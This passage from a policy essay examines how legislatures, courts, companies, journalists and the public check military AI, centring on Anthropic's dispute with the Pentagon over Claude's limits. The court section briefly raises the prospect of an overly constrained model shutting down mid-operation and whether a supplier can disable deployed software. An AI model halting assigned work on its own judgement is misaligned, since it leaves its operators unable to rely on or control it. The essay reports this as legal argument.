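War on the Rocks describes the House as favouring industry and innovation and the Senate as sometimes "more rigid". It also reports that lawmakers worry the Pentagon has not used the flexible buying powers Congress has already given it. If they are right, the department's own habits cause some of the slowness, and fewer legal limits would not fix that part.

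The argument that laws become outdated as technology changes applies to some kinds of law more than others. A statute that set a maximum error rate for image-recognition models would date quickly, but one that required the armed forces to record who approved a strike, and which version of which model had recommended it, would apply just as well to future software. Congress can also revise its rules in each year's defence act. Rules made by officials can age too. The Pentagon left the first version of Directive 3000.09 in place for more than ten years before rewriting it.

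Review times can depend on risk. Congress could let a minor update go into use as soon as it passes an automated test on stored pictures, and reserve the six-week review for a new type of target or a new region. The Senate's two tiers are similar, but they sort systems by the human judgement each requires rather than by the size of an update.

### The German vote on deployments

In 1994 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament (the Bundestag) must approve armed deployments abroad, normally before they begin. Under a 2005 law, the government's request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and it can end a mission it has approved. In an emergency the government may act first and seek approval afterwards.

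Ministers therefore have to defend each mission in public, and again whenever they want to extend it. The government nearly always wins because its coalition holds the majority, but it often negotiates the terms beforehand with legislators whose votes it needs. A mandate does not have to name the troops' targeting software, but the Bundestag could ask for that, at least in general terms, when it debates the troops' capabilities. It is less clear how the rule would apply if a few people at a base in Germany ran an operation remotely with AI, because the rule was designed for a time when using force abroad meant sending soldiers there.

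The Bundestag's budget committee also has to approve defence contracts worth more than €25 million, which gives legislators a say over particular weapons. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then part of the governing coalition, refused to support arming the Bundeswehr's Heron drones, saying the country had not debated it enough. The committees approved the missiles in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had changed many minds. A supporter of arming the drones would say the delay left German troops less protected for more than a year. But it also meant that Germans argued publicly about the weapon before their forces had it, whereas Americans had no such debate about Maven. The threshold works less well for software, because an army can buy it through many small licences and upgrades.

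### The House of Lords inquiry

The British government does not legally need Parliament's consent to use force. The House of Commons voted against military action in Syria in 2013 and the government complied, but in 2018 Theresa May ordered air strikes there without asking Parliament first. British legislators have relied more on inquiries, in which a committee gathers evidence for months and publishes recommendations.

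The House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023, and its report, *Proceed with Caution*, appeared that December. The committee wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control at every stage of a system's life, and work for a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. It also wanted Parliament to have enough time and information to examine policy before ministers settled it, and it warned ministers not to use secrecy to avoid accountability.

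The government replied in February 2024 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that humans would keep political control of nuclear weapons. But it declined to adopt a definition of fully autonomous weapons, arguing that one would not help its policy and could complicate international negotiations. This weakens the first assurance, because without a definition Parliament cannot easily tell whether the government has bought such a weapon.

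The inquiry had advantages over an American hearing. Its members had most of a year, could question witnesses at length, and did not have to face an election. They put a large amount of expert evidence on the public record, and the government had to answer each recommendation in writing, so anyone can see which ones it refused. But the committee could not require ministers to hand over classified test results or to change anything. The Ministry of Defence published its rules on dependable AI nine months after the government's reply. The rules address some of the same issues as the committee's recommendations, but they are departmental policy, so a later minister can rewrite them without a vote in Parliament.

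## Companies, courts, journalists and the public as outside checks

Where legislatures have set few limits on military AI, a supplier can try to set its own by contract. Anthropic did this for two uses of Claude, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. The lawsuits that followed put internal emails, contract terms and a Pentagon risk memo on the public record.

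### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts with the same ceiling.

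That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts.

In the same month, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with Claude's help. An Anthropic executive then asked a contractor about the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to the use.

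On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two statutes. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

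### The replacement contracts

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The contract language it published allowed use for all lawful purposes, but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That restriction may forbid very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgement, not a human in the loop. OpenAI also promised technical safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, although he was describing a competitor that had just won the work.

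Michael told reporters that by September the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Claude, and that all of the Maven work had moved months before. He said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better and found Grok faster, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake. He was defending his own decision, but he was right about the dependence, because it made one supplier's terms matter more than they would have if the department could have switched in a week.

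### Who should decide what is lawful use

The government argues that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. If Congress has not forbidden a use of force, the decision belongs to officials whom the public can hold responsible, and a company that reserves part of that decision has taken a power nobody gave it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. On this view, a base commander with two minutes to stop a swarm of drones should not need a company's permission to protect his troops, even if the only defence fast enough depends on a model whose terms forbid autonomous fire.

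Anthropic argues that a use can be lawful only because nobody has yet written a law about it. American agencies already buy location data collected by phone apps, usually without a warrant. A few analysts could never read the records of millions of people, but a language model could combine them into a profile of each person. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. As Claude's developer, Anthropic is in a good position to know that. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it change suppliers.

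These positions conflict less than the insults suggested. A government can insist on terms it considers essential, and a company can decline to sell on those terms. But "all lawful purposes" sounds more restrictive than it is, because the department's lawyers will usually decide what is lawful, often in secret and without review by a judge. Hegseth's argument from democracy would be stronger if Congress had debated the two uses and chosen to permit them.

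### The rulings of August and September 2026

Anthropic had to challenge the government's actions under each statute in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court was reluctant to take on "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during a war.

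The statute before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. By the time she gave her final ruling on 27 August, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Anthropic had shown that it could not alter Claude or shut it down once the model was on military systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before use. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a fair process. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

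On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 statute behind it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic has no kill switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep an old version for ever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down mid-operation.

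Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the statute was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology firms, takes a similar view in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Its members have an obvious interest, but the danger is real because a supplier that discovers a fault in its own model now has a reason to say less about it.

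The two courts could reach different results on the designations because the statutes define risk differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute she applied. But they disagreed about whether the same events showed retaliation. Lin concluded that Hegseth and Trump wanted to make an example of a critic, while the panel's majority found that Anthropic had lost the work because it refused a contract term. The email of 4 March supports Lin's doubt that officials feared sabotage, but it also fits the majority's view that the argument was about wording.

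Both rulings remain in effect, so the designation under the 2018 law stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

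### A contract clause as a substitute for a statute

The dispute made clear to the public, as years of hearings had not, that American law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon wanted to keep its options open. It also gave legislators two specific questions to answer, and some of the Senate bills of 2026 closely follow Anthropic's limits. But most of the argument was about who had been arrogant and who should have a veto. No judge had to decide whether a language model should be allowed to select targets, and neither side published an error rate.

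The court record also shows that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. If an officer had used Claude to compile profiles of American protesters, the company would probably have learned about it from press reports. It could then have complained, sued or declined to supply the next version.

A statute would bind every supplier and every office, whereas Anthropic's terms bound only users of Claude and stopped applying when the department bought something else. A company can also drop a clause in private when it needs the revenue, while Congress has to repeal a law in public. And a civilian injured by an autonomous weapon would normally have no right to enforce the contract, because she is not a party to it.

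A contract clause can be faster than legislation. Anthropic could write one as soon as its tests showed a weakness, while Congress has still not settled the same questions. Contracts are therefore best suited to temporary, technical limits, such as a warning that a particular version has not passed tests in snow. The company could publish the evidence, the Pentagon could dispute it, and legislators could decide whether to make the limit permanent. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so a European laboratory that refused a military use would also have only its contract to rely on, as Constantin points out.

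### Protest by employees

Employees can object before a company signs a military contract, and they know more about the models than most outsiders. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons.

The protest ended Google's work on the project, but other firms took over and Palantir built the current system. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge. A year later hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to refuse the same uses that Anthropic was refusing. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway, and Google's Gemini stayed on the military's chatbot portal.

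Engineers have the most influence when they are hard to replace and the contract is small compared with the company's other business, as Project Maven was for Google in 2018. But they do not represent the public: a few thousand well-paid people in California may hold views about war that most voters reject, and many of them have never met anyone who would have to fight without the tool. Their protest is more useful as a way to inform the public, since few people had heard of Maven before Google's staff objected to it.

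Microsoft's experience in 2025 shows how employees, reporters and a supplier can each provide something the others lack. Workers had been protesting for months about the company's contracts with the Israeli military. In August, *The Guardian* and the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* jointly reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft had promised not to read its customers' data, so it could not check the content. It reviewed its own business records instead, found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September disabled some of the unit's services. It also dismissed several protesters.

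### Why victims of strikes rarely reach court

Anthropic could sue because the government had punished it openly and the company could prove its losses. The family of someone killed in an AI-assisted strike will usually find it much harder to sue, and may not know that AI was involved.

American judges tend to treat targeting as a matter for elected officials. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit brought on behalf of two men killed in a 2012 drone strike in Yemen, holding that judges could not second-guess the decision to attack. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this result but was unhappy with it, writing that congressional oversight "is a joke — and a bad one at that". If she was right, neither the courts nor Congress were effectively checking such strikes.

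Relatives of the two men also sued in Germany, because signals for American drones pass through a relay station at Ramstein air base. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in July 2025, though it did examine the legal standards behind the strikes. It held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. An AI system running on servers in Germany might one day provide that connection.

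The state-secrets privilege can end a case that survives these objections. It lets the American government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the government's claim of secrecy, although no judge had read the report. In 2000 a victim's daughter found a declassified copy, which described an engine fire and neglected maintenance but revealed almost nothing about the secret equipment.

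The government could make the same claim in a lawsuit over a targeting model. The family would need the model's test results and the strike's audit trail, and officials could plausibly call both secret. A court might also dismiss a suit against the model's supplier. In 2010 a federal appeals court in California voted 6–5 to dismiss a suit against Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary accused of arranging flights to secret CIA prisons, because a trial would risk exposing state secrets.

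Judges already have a better procedure for criminal trials. Under a 1980 law, the government can give the defence an unclassified summary of a secret document if the judge finds that the summary allows a fair trial. Congress could extend this to civil cases. A judge, helped by a technical adviser with security clearance, would then read the strike record, and the family would receive a statement such as "a model marked the vehicle, and nobody compared the mark with another source". An enemy would already know where the missile landed, so the statement would reveal very little.

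### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone can request records from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, and can sue if the agency refuses. The agency is supposed to answer within 20 working days, but requests about military operations often take years. The agency may withhold properly classified information and a supplier's trade secrets, and may sometimes refuse even to confirm whether a record exists.

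After years of requests and litigation, the reporter Azmat Khan obtained more than 1,300 military assessments of civilian harm in Iraq and Syria, and *The New York Times* published her analysis of them in December 2021. The assessments described misidentified targets, poor video and civilians who went unnoticed. None recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. Khan also visited about a hundred of the places concerned and found deaths that the military's reviewers had missed. The Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm followed in 2022.

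Her method would work less well for AI, because such assessments have not covered the technology used to choose targets, and reporters cannot obtain records that nobody made. A reporter would probably do better to ask for documents that the department has to create anyway, such as contracts, training slides for operators, waivers of Directive 3000.09 and the "model cards" that describe imagery models. Even with the error rates blacked out, a model card would show which conditions the testers had tried, and the reporter could ask why a condition such as snow was missing.

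British officials generally have to weigh the public interest in disclosing defence information against the harm. A requester can therefore argue that 1,000 strikes a day make a review procedure important enough to publish. In the United States, that argument does not normally help once a court accepts that the information is properly classified. But British officials are the first to apply the public interest test, and information that came from the intelligence agencies is exempt from it.

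### Investigative reporting and leaks

Reporters can work much faster than courts or people who file public records requests. General Mark Milley called the mistaken Kabul strike of August 2021 "righteous". *The New York Times* used security-camera video and interviews to show that the driver of the targeted car was an aid worker. It did not need leaked secrets because this evidence was available in Kabul. The Pentagon admitted the mistake a week after the report.

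Software leaves much less evidence at a strike site than a bomb does. A reporter can work out from a crater what kind of bomb fell, but she needs an insider to tell her whether a model had ranked the building or how long an officer looked at the recommendation. Most of what the public has heard about ignored warnings at Minab and about Israel's Lavender system came from insiders, usually unnamed. They may want to hurt a rival office, and each may have seen only part of the process. Reporters can reduce the risk of being misled by asking several sources separately and requesting documents, but readers often have to trust that they did.

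Journalists' sources risk prison. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter secret documents about drone strikes. According to one document, nearly nine in ten of the people killed during five months of an operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. In 2021 a judge sentenced Hale to 45 months in prison. American law does not allow the defence that a disclosure served the public interest, so a jury could not have weighed the value of that figure against the harm of releasing it.

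Publishers have much stronger protection. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. The law therefore discourages insiders from revealing a fault far more than it discourages newspapers from publishing it.

Leaks are a poor way to decide what the public learns. Someone who leaks a file to expose a model's high rate of false alarms may also reveal which objects the model misidentifies, because the file contains both. A military that published a rounded error rate after a delay would remove one of the better reasons for leaking the whole file.

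### The Pentagon's press rules

In September 2025 the Pentagon told reporters who worked in the building that they would have to sign new rules to keep their passes. Under the first version, officials had to approve even unclassified information before its release. After protests the department revised the text but kept the power to treat a reporter as a security risk for soliciting unauthorised disclosures. Nearly every major news organisation refused to sign, including Fox News, where Hegseth used to work. Their reporters handed in their passes in October.

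The department argued that a press pass is a privilege and that it has to protect secrets in its own headquarters. That is a fair reason to keep reporters out of certain corridors, but a much weaker reason to penalise questions, because asking officials about troubled programmes is a large part of a defence reporter's job. An engineer who is asked about secret work may decline to answer, and she is the one responsible for protecting the secret.

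*The New York Times* sued in December. On 20 March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that the policy violated the First and Fifth Amendments, partly because reporters could not tell which ordinary questions might get their passes revoked. The Pentagon then closed the press area inside the building and required escorts for visiting reporters. In April Friedman found that the Pentagon had not complied with his order, and the government appealed.

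National security reporting continued under the rules. Most of the disclosures about AI in the war with Iran came after reporters had left the building, which suggests that important sources prefer to talk elsewhere. Losing access probably does more harm to smaller stories. A reporter who meets the same programme manager every week may hear that testing has slipped by three months, which nobody would risk their career to leak. She can also check a rumour in ten minutes and drop it if it is wrong. Without that contact, the public is likely to see fewer routine reports of delays and faults, and reporters are likely to depend more on sources who are angry enough to contact them.

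### Monitoring by civil society

Independent groups track civilian deaths even when no scandal has drawn attention to them. Airwars, the British organisation that traced the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, collects local reports, photographs and names after air strikes and grades how reliable each claim is. It estimated that at least 8,000 civilians had died in the American-led campaign against Islamic State, while the coalition acknowledged about 1,400. Some of the difference comes from the standard of proof, because the coalition could reject a claim that it had too little information to assess, while Airwars could accept one based on several credible local sources.

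Such counts can only roughly test a government's claim that AI makes war more precise, because monitors usually do not know which strikes used AI. A yearly list of the campaigns in which each system recommended targets would help monitors a great deal without revealing how any system works.

### What surveys show

Pollsters mostly find that people dislike the idea of machines that kill by themselves. Ipsos conducted the largest international survey between November 2020 and January 2021 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It asked nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries how they felt about the use in war of weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. Sixty-one per cent were opposed and 21 per cent were in favour.

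The sponsor wanted a ban, although the description was reasonably neutral. The date matters more, because respondents answered before ChatGPT, the drone war in Ukraine and the campaign in Iran, any of which could have changed their minds in either direction.

In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when they read that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. Polls that mention neither will therefore tend to find more opposition than politicians would face during a war.

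In a more recent American survey, Gallup questioned 3,128 adults in the spring of 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The result is more persuasive because the sponsor had little reason to want it. But the question was about AI in general, and someone who wants strict rules for a chatbot that gives medical advice may not want them for a system that shoots down missiles.

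None of these polls can settle whether the Pentagon should have accepted Anthropic's limits. A poll about the dispute could fairly ask "Should a company be able to stop the military from using its product?" or "Should the military be able to use AI to watch Americans?", and the two questions would probably produce majorities on opposite sides.

### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel gives ordinary people time to think before they give an opinion. Organisers choose members by lot so that they resemble the population, and the members read briefings, question experts who disagree and discuss the problem in small groups. In 2019 more than 500 American voters did this over a long weekend near Dallas, on several issues including foreign policy. Many changed their minds, which suggests that a quick poll can record opinions that people would not keep after a few hours' thought.

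In a study published in 2025, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London surveyed about 3,500 British adults on how the national security agencies process personal data, by hand and by machine, and also brought together a panel of about 30 people. In the survey, more people supported the processing than opposed it, even for sensitive data such as medical records. About six in ten said they understood the agencies' work only slightly or not at all. The support may therefore be real but shallow, and a scandal could quickly reverse it. The study concerned surveillance, not targeting, where a mistake can kill someone within minutes.

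### What an uninformed public can judge

People do not need to understand neural networks to decide what a weapon may be used for, and engineers have no special expertise in such questions. The public can say whether the armed forces should use AI to find missile launchers, pick individuals out of a crowd or monitor their own citizens. It can also decide who should answer for a mistake, and how much risk to strangers it will accept to protect its own troops.

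Members of the public can judge how much error is acceptable if somebody gives them accurate numbers. Suppose an area contains 100 launchers, and engineers can set a model in two ways. At the cautious setting, it finds 75 launchers and wrongly marks five civilian vehicles as launchers. At the aggressive setting, it finds 90 and wrongly marks 30. The aggressive setting therefore finds 15 more launchers but wrongly marks 25 more civilian vehicles, or five for every three extra launchers. A panel could discuss whether this is acceptable when each surviving launcher might hit a town.

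Suppose that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong marks before anyone fires, without rejecting any real launchers. The aggressive setting then leads to five extra strikes on civilian vehicles, or one for every three extra launchers. Many people would rightly answer differently in this case. But they cannot find out for themselves whether reviewers really catch 80 per cent, whether the test included snow, or whether an enemy has started using decoys, so testers have to establish these facts.

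The wording can also change the answer. "Correct 95 per cent of the time" sounds safer than "wrong one time in 20", and neither phrase includes how many vehicles the model will examine. A panel should see the expected number of mistaken strikes in a campaign, calculated by people outside the programme, and the expected downsides of using the cautious setting.

A defence ministry that organised such a panel could also choose friendly experts and leave out awkward cases. Parliament or an independent auditor would be a better host, and a critic of the programme should help write the briefing. The panel's answer should not bind a commander, because 100 people chosen by lot, like Anthropic, have no authority to run a war. But ministers could be required to reply in writing, as the British government did to the House of Lords, and explain any decision to accept more civilian deaths than the panel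 would.
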